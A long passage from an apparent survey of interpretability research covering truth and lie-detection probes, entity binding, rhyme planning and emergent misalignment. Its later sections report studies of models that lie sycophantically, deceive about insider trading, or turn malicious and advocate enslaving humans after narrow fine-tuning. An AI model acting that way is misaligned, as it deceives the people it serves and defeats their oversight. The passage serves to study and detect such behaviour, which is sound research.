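A probe can also reduce this loss to zero by outputting 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it, regardless of whether the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations so that the two groups had the same average and spread. But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, their probes still learned to do this. At layer 56, the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, depending on the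 training run.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated the problem more directly in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and other unsupervised methods then tended to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. The paper also proves that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over other properties. For any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for a pair when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. Which property the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

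CCS doesn't use truth labels, but it still relies on the researcher's assumption that truth is the most prominent thing that behaves consistently across a statement and its negation.

### One truth variable or several

Evidence from other domains is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found almost perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, which suggests that models have several truth variables. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred to new tasks much better than probes trained on a single dataset. This suggests that the earlier training data were too narrow.

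Probes with perpendicular directions can still track the same concept. Even probes that point in largely opposite directions can agree. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but if the activations vary only along the first axis, the second weight never affects the result, and the probes classify everything identically. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

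Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model switched its answer to one preferred by a user who claimed expertise.

The probes did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this test, because the user expected false ones. On these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUC near 0, and a probe for whether a statement is what the user expects should have one near 1. The actual AUCs were close to 0.55, so the probes did not consistently track either. This may not be a fair transfer test, though, since a true statement made in a game of pretence is not obviously a lie.

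A failed transfer has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results when the researcher adds the difficult inputs to the training data.

| What the model represents | Probe trained on both kinds of input | Same probe on a new kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Another property that usually matches truth | Fails where the property and truth differ | Fails where they differ |
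| A separate truth variable for each kind | Works | Fails |
| One truth variable that the original data did not isolate | Works | Works |

For negation in simple factual sentences, the evidence favours a single variable that the original data did not isolate. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences works on new topics, at least in the middle layers. Adding negated sentences helped less in Levinstein and Herrmann's test, but this is weak evidence against a single variable because they added sentences from only one topic and tested only late layers.

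Sycophancy is harder to explain. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it performed well on every one. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction, but a probe that sums several specific directions can also perform well on every dataset. Suppose a model represents factual errors and sycophantic lies along two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. A probe for factual errors then gives a signal of 0 on sycophancy, whereas a probe along the sum of the two directions gives a signal of 1 on both, even though the two share no variable in the model.

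Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes. These worked within their own domain but were near chance elsewhere, so the model also has domain-specific directions. Steering Llama-8B along most of the domain-specific directions made it favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more, while steering along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of domain-specific ones. However, testing with factual questions gave directions trained on facts an advantage.

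The transfer failure also comes partly from the training that turned these models into assistants. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.74 in the original versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B.

All of these probes are also built on the assumption that every statement is either true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" as an example of a sentence that doesn't clearly fit either label. In 2025, researchers added a third class for statements that are neither true nor false, and found a signal distinct from those for true and false. A probe with two classes must classify such statements as one or the other, and its score on clear-cut facts doesn't reveal this problem.

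### From false statements to deception

A model can say something false by mistake, so a probe that detects false statements doesn't necessarily detect lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect deception, using simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. In test scenarios such as hiding insider trading, the probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUC of at least 0.96.

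*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) later compared the Apollo probe with a new probe, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a language model that judges the written reasoning. All four methods worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82 on these models, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

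These results depend on deciding which responses are lies. In the benchmark Liars' Bench, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes it, a reply is a lie if three conditions hold:

- the prompt told the model to deceive;
- the reply is wrong;
- the model otherwise gets that statement right.

The last condition excludes honest mistakes. But a probe trained on such data could learn to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie, so the audit study also tests its probes on other types of lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

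Role-play makes labeling even harder. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that a probe could not tell the answers apart by detecting the character. Bürger, who worked on the study, had earlier been optimistic that the two-direction approach could lead to robust lie detection. The paper recommends training data in which truth varies independently of other concepts.

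*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations also did badly on longer conversations where the lie came before the end. Ending every prompt with a fixed instruction to think about truth and lies improved the results considerably. As with negation, part of the failure came from where and how the researchers read the model's activations.

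Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Similarly, a seller can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that a car passed its last inspection without mentioning that the inspection was six years ago. "False statement" is the wrong concept for detecting this kind of deception.

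### Whether models have beliefs to report

"Belief" and "lie" are words people use to explain each other's behaviour, and a language model may have no state that corresponds to them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) makes this objection precise by distinguishing belief from *acceptance*. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Either would make a model treat a statement as true, so a probe trained on labelled sentences cannot distinguish them.

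Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer does not always mean that the model is lying. Some researchers concluded that models lie after early studies found that probes were sometimes right when the model's answer was wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) identified three ways probes and answers can disagree. Often the probe simply gave better probabilities when the model's answer was uncertain.

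Levinstein and Herrmann reject the common argument that language models don't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They argue that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen in a one-layer model trained on text where true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Separating true from false helped the model predict what came next, and it developed a linear representation of the difference. This makes it plausible that larger models have a truth variable, but not that the variable works like human belief.

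Friedman and Duede describe four conditions, proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein in 2024, that a representation must meet to count as a belief. It should usually be accurate, be logically coherent, work across domains, and guide what the model does. The experiments in this section test these conditions separately. The general direction t_G is accurate and handles negation in simple sentences, but sycophancy casts doubt on whether it works across domains, and the steering results cast doubt on whether the model uses it.

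Friedman and Duede respond that even these conditions would not rule out acceptance. They want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes and check whether the model still treats the same statement as true. Existing truth probes are sensitive to context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) studied statements that followed supporting or contradicting sentences, and measured several kinds of inconsistency in the probes' answers. Beliefs should change with new evidence, so a useful test would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same.

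## Entity binding and interventions with unexpected results

When a language model reads "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam" and then "What does Tim love?", it can't have learned the answer in training, so its activations must link Tim to jam. Researchers call this linking *entity binding*. By 2024, interventions supported an account of how models do it, but the same kind of intervention produced unexpected results on longer lists.

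### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same abstract tag to both members of a pair. "Ann" and "pie" get the first tag, and "Tim" and "jam" get the second. To answer a question about Tim's food, the model retrieves the food with the same tag as Tim.

They tested this on LLaMA 30B with lists of two people and the countries they live in. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 examples. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags and leave the countries unchanged. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both sets of tags restored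 accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

The tag does not record a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the model's position information for the two names, its answers hardly changed.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, identified the tag that links an object to its box as the pair's order in the list. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects and the boxes that held them. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, they found a direction along which the boxes' activations lay in list order. Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". Adding filler words before the list shifted every listed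 word's position in the text but had almost no effect on the values along this direction.

On this *positional* account, the model finds Tim's position in the list, which is second, and returns the second food. A few results did not quite fit. In one of the examples from Dai and colleagues, the third step gave "map" again instead of "coat", the fourth item. They explained that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next. That may be right, but it keeps list position as the only variable. Feng and Steinhardt had also found that the model failed to distinguish tags whose vectors were close together, which could cause errors in a list that needs many tags.

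### A patch with four possible answers

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares the positional account with two alternatives. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model stores the name "Tim" and looks for the food bound to that name. In the *reflexive* mechanism, an earlier step has found a pointer to the answer, and the model follows it to the word in the list.

All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts for which patching would make them disagree:

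| | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer without a patch | Tea | Pie |

They copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. They did this at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet retrieved it. The answer then depends on which information the model uses:

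| Information in the patch | Matching pair in the receiving prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: second | Joe loves jam | Jam |
| Name: Ann | Ann loves ale | Ale |
| Pointer: to "pie" | Pete loves pie | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim loves tea | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". A copied answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the first prompt. The model did not output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so nothing generally prevents it from naming something that is missing from the list.

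### What happened in the middle of the list

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B gave the answer predicted by position when the patch pointed to the start or end of the list. For positions in the middle, it did so only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers were those predicted by the name or the pointer. Some matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the position in the patch, so the model may represent middle positions only approximately.

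Whether the model uses the name or the pointer depends mostly on word order, because the activations at a word can only contain information from that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can include Tim's name, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the food whose activations include that name. The activations at "Tim" cannot include "tea", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model needs a pointer to "Tim", which it can store at "tea" and retrieve when the question mentions tea. The patching results fit this explanation, since the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its clause and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first.

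Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested every model on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

They then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Let p, l and r be the places in the list that the position, name and pointer in the patch lead to. The score of the item in place i is

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r].

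N is a bell curve centred on p, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on p, and the weights w_L and w_R depend on l and r. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's outputs and measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages over questions about the first, second and third item in a group:

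| Account | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Exact position, name and pointer | 0.85 |
| Blurred position, name and pointer | 0.95 |

The exact-position account does worse than giving every item the same probability, because it puts all its probability on one item, which is often the wrong one. The full formula also reached 0.92 to 0.95 on Qwen2.5 7B, the only other model it was fitted to.

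The 0.95 comes from comparing probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of p, l and r, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The patches also create a conflict between position, name and pointer that ordinary prompts do not contain. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the pointer, the model consistently chose the item they agreed on. The 20% figure therefore measures how often the model follows position when the signals conflict, which may differ from how much position contributes to normal answers.

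### Why short lists hid the error

The positional mechanism works well at both ends of a list, and a list of two pairs has no middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that position had less effect on the middle groups as the number of groups grew. Longer lists also contain more text, so they added filler sentences to the shorter lists to match the length of the longest. The results changed only slightly, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the amount of text.

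Short lists also allow too few answers to distinguish the three mechanisms. Each mechanism must lead to a different answer, and all three must differ from the answer given when a patch has no effect, so the list needs at least four pairs. With two pairs, if a patch changes the answer to another item on the list, there is only one item it can be, whichever mechanism is responsible.

Feng and Steinhardt partly avoided this problem by averaging over many names, so that their vectors carried little information about any particular name. Their result is good evidence that position can control the answer in a short list, but it was a mistake to expect the same in longer lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also uses two pairs for this intervention and counts a switch to the other answer as a success, so it cannot show what a model does in the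 middle of a long list.

### Learning from interventions that partly fail

If a model relies on a single variable and a patch replaces that variable completely, the patch should produce the predicted answer on every input. When success depends on some property of the input, such as the place in the list, the hypothesis is probably missing something related to that property. An answer that no hypothesis predicts is a more specific clue. "Ale" and "pie" would both look like random errors to a researcher who assumed the model used only position, but they pointed to two missing variables. The answers near the patched position had a different cause. The hypothesis included the right variable but treated the position as exact, while the model stores a blurred one.

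Researchers often report one average success rate for an intervention, which hides these patterns. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them. The method links two inputs if patching between them gives the predicted result in both directions, then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.

They applied this to the positional account with lists of ten items. Only 24% of possible links existed. The method separated prompts about items 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the account worked, from prompts about items 4 to 9, although the researchers had not set it up to consider list position. When they selected prompts by list position, 90% of patches succeeded. Selecting prompts with a classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%, so list position may not be the only thing that determines where the account works.

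A simpler experiment shows how such groups can reveal a missing variable. Li and colleagues trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They first hypothesized that one location in the model stored the final answer, and patching there succeeded about 78% of the time. The method then divided the inputs by whether A and B were both true. Patches almost always worked within each group but often failed between them.

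The explanation is that the location stored only C. If A and B are not both true, C is the same as the final answer. If they are both true, the final answer is "true" whatever C is. Patching C therefore gives the wrong result only when C is false in the source and "A and B" has different values in the two inputs. If A, B and C are independent, the probability of this is

1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, or about 19%.

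A location that stores only C should therefore pass the test for the final answer 81% of the time, close to the 78% observed. A different variable that matches the assumed one on most inputs can produce a fairly high success rate.

The method can also cause an intervention to succeed only partly. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the part of its activations that stores a city's language. Patches between cities succeeded only 14.3% of the time, but patches among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones succeeded about 98% of the time. They concluded that their search method had found a few coarse clusters instead of a general representation of language. A patch can also produce a misleading result by activating pathways that the model does not normally use.

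### Other tasks and other models

Models' ordinary mistakes only partly match the patching results. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of assignments, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question. In the seven models they analysed, list position helped predict which questions a model would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.84. But the wrong answers came from neighbouring places in the list no more often than chance. A blurred position alone would not explain this. The models also did best on early items and did not improve at the end of the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test the combined account, and they caution that the filler makes their experiment hard to compare with the patching experiment.

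Whether interventions work less well in the middle of the context also depends on what the model is tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies CodeLlama 13B on descriptions of boxes whose contents change. Interventions on a tag for objects that exist in a box seemed to work better at the ends of the context than in the middle, while interventions on a tag for removed objects worked about equally well throughout.

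Training also affects the mix of mechanisms. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the patching test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to prompts with up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position, while one also trained on images mostly matched the content of the words.

A single list position is also not enough when each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B use two indices, one for the person and one for the relation, which together form a grid in activation space. When the researchers moved the activation for a city around this grid, the model's score for that city was highest when the activation was in the cell for the city's own person and relation. Relations with similar meanings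 had similar indices, so the relation index reflects meaning as well as order.

The researchers' grid could still differ from the way the model divides up the same information. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for locating features, including binding features, in the vectors that attention heads compare. In a small test network, the method correctly recovered the variables the researchers had defined, but the network had split each variable into independent parts, so locating a variable does not show that the network treats it as one unit.

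Models may also hold binding information that they use for only some questions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's main trait from the model's activations. While the model read about one character, its activations also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. These directions are tied to the roles of current and previous character, much like Claude's emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not whether anyone in the story was tall.

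This limit should matter when a sentence forces a model to bind two pairs at the same word, as in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." The open-weight models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested did little better than chance on such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them. Newer models may therefore bind entities in ways that these experiments have not found.

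## Features nobody was looking for

Patching can only compare hypotheses researchers already have, but SAEs and similar tools can suggest features nobody has thought of. In two cases from 2025, such features contradicted what researchers expected, one about when a model chooses a rhyme and the other about what a model learns from bad examples.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise, writing most of the second line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

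The researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features. It is a relative of the SAE that reproduces the output of a model's neuron layers instead of rebuilding activations. The method also estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, so the researchers could trace the word "rabbit" back to its causes.

The trace led to the newline token between the two lines. Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line. These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line.

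The transcoder only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. Doing this at the newline changed the last word, but doing it at any other token had no effect. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line listed as a success ends in "hare", so the 70% may include some lines that ended with a related word instead.

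The features also affected words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" feature promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

The transcoder supplied the features, the tokens where they were active and their estimated effects, but Lindsey and colleagues had to recognise the features as a plan. The "green" feature alone does not indicate a plan, because it is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text. The researchers read example texts, labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. "Rabbit" was a familiar concept, but their original concept set had no variable for the word the next line would end with.

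"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right feature. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Rhyming in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They steered 23 open-weight models by adding the difference between the average activations for two rhymes, a simpler method that needs no dictionary. Adding this difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

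An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. A model that didn't plan would also use that word to pick a rhyme, so changing the word's sound would change the rhyme either way. The rest of the second line provides better evidence. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering favored the new rhyme about as much.

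In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered a model towards a new rhyme and checked whether the middle of the resulting line made that rhyme more likely than the original middle did. The new middle made little difference. In these models, features that detect the approaching end of the line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier text. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

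The two tests may disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could get the rhyme from there, whatever the middle of the second line contained. The same models do plan over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B activates features for "accountant", which lead it to write "an" instead of "a".

A probe alone would have been misleading here. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. But patching the newline changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, where up to 63% of completions switched to the patched rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). The effect was close to zero in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so those models stored the rhyme at the newline without using it there.

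### Bad behaviour from a narrow fault

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

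The description "write insecure code" fits the training data but does not predict this behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that such intuitive descriptions fail to capture how fine-tuning changes a model. They first showed that the effect was not specific to code. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers.

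They then compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before its training as an assistant.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
3. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned one.
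4. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by the result and kept the top 1,000.
5. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
6. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.
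7. They interpreted these ten by examining the texts that activated them most.

The feature researchers named "toxic persona" had only the tenth-largest increase, but it had the strongest effect when they steered with it.

### What the "toxic persona" feature responds to

In web text, the feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. One of the top passages quotes wartime airmen joking about firing at mansions. Activation often peaked on words other than the most offensive ones, so a keyword search might have missed the pattern.

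In chat logs, the feature was active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions. It was most active on those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation distinguished these from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that the feature represents a type of character rather than a single trait.

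Many of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and descriptions of what not to do. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Saying that fine-tuning made the model "evil" is therefore too coarse a description of what changed.

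Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned to imitate many characters from its training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including malicious characters, which also behave badly in other situations. To test part of this explanation, they added the toxic persona direction to the original model and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. Strengthening this one feature lowered the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice, meaning the model fit them better, and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice.

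### Steering and retraining

Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the subjects tested. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test at that level.

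Retraining quickly reversed most of the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, the model that had learned insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. Even with further training, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Retraining on another subject seems to suppress general misalignment more than it removes the original fault.

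For this search, the researchers already knew how the models misbehaved and had prompts that revealed it. In a real audit they might not have this information, so they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data.

| Feature | Rank with the 44 prompts | Rank with fine-tuning data only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
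| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

Someone reading descriptions of the top 100 features could still have noticed the first four. But measuring the effect of steering requires knowing which behaviour to measure, so that person would have had to recognise these features as a warning without steering results. Wang and colleagues leave this problem open.

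### How much depends on the person choosing

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, instead of with the original model. To see why this matters, suppose that fine-tuning on medical advice changes two features like this:

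| Feature | Original model | After good advice | After bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Villains' speech | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Compared with the original model, the medical vocabulary feature rises by 0.7 and the villains' speech feature by 0.4, so the less relevant feature ranks higher. Compared with the model trained on good advice, only the villains' speech feature rises. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over different subjects, which shrinks changes specific to one subject.

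Even with the better comparison, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features, some written by a language model, and chose 126 that seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Of these, 25 (20%) caused misalignment when used for steering. The size of a feature's increase did not predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment.

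To test whether their choices had helped, they also steered each model with 50 random features from the same top 200. In the three models for which they report averages, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for chosen ones. The SAE supplied the candidates, but finding the ones that mattered depended heavily on human judgement. Wang and colleagues relied on it less at this stage, because they steered with all 1,000 candidates and named the features afterwards.

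The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3 27B, resembled OpenAI's toxic persona. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. This shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it does so in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a feature tests that better, and the results varied. Subtracting one feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment to about 1%, but subtracting the features that had caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it.

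Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the web pages that most activated some of these features. The models mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned, which suggests that malicious characters in ordinary text are not enough to cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers written in the same way from random pages. The content therefore matters, but so does the format or the machine-written style. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role.

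### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Researchers chose the name "persona" for these features, but "style" might fit some of the evidence almost as well. On one measure in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the separation was 1.65 for texts with contrasting personas, 1.62 for contrasting styles, and 0.41 for contrasting topics. The paper relies on a different measurement to distinguish persona from style.

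*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than only moving the assistant towards a harmful one. To test this, the paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as the original model would when playing various characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the characters stayed distinct, that would show that the persona can shift without a collapse.

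A third explanation depends on superposition. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, Minegishi and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic features in activation space. Strengthening one direction also strengthens others that overlap with it, so the effect could spread without the model adopting a character. The explanations could all be partly right. Most of them rest on similar tests, in which a language model grades answers to a small set of open-ended questions. Critics have called these tests unrealistic and sensitive to the grading thresholds.

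### Finding concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are good at finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, but less useful when a researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it. Lindsey and colleagues' study is one of its two main examples. The search that led to the toxic persona feature also started without a specified concept, though Peng and Movva's paper does not discuss emergent misalignment.

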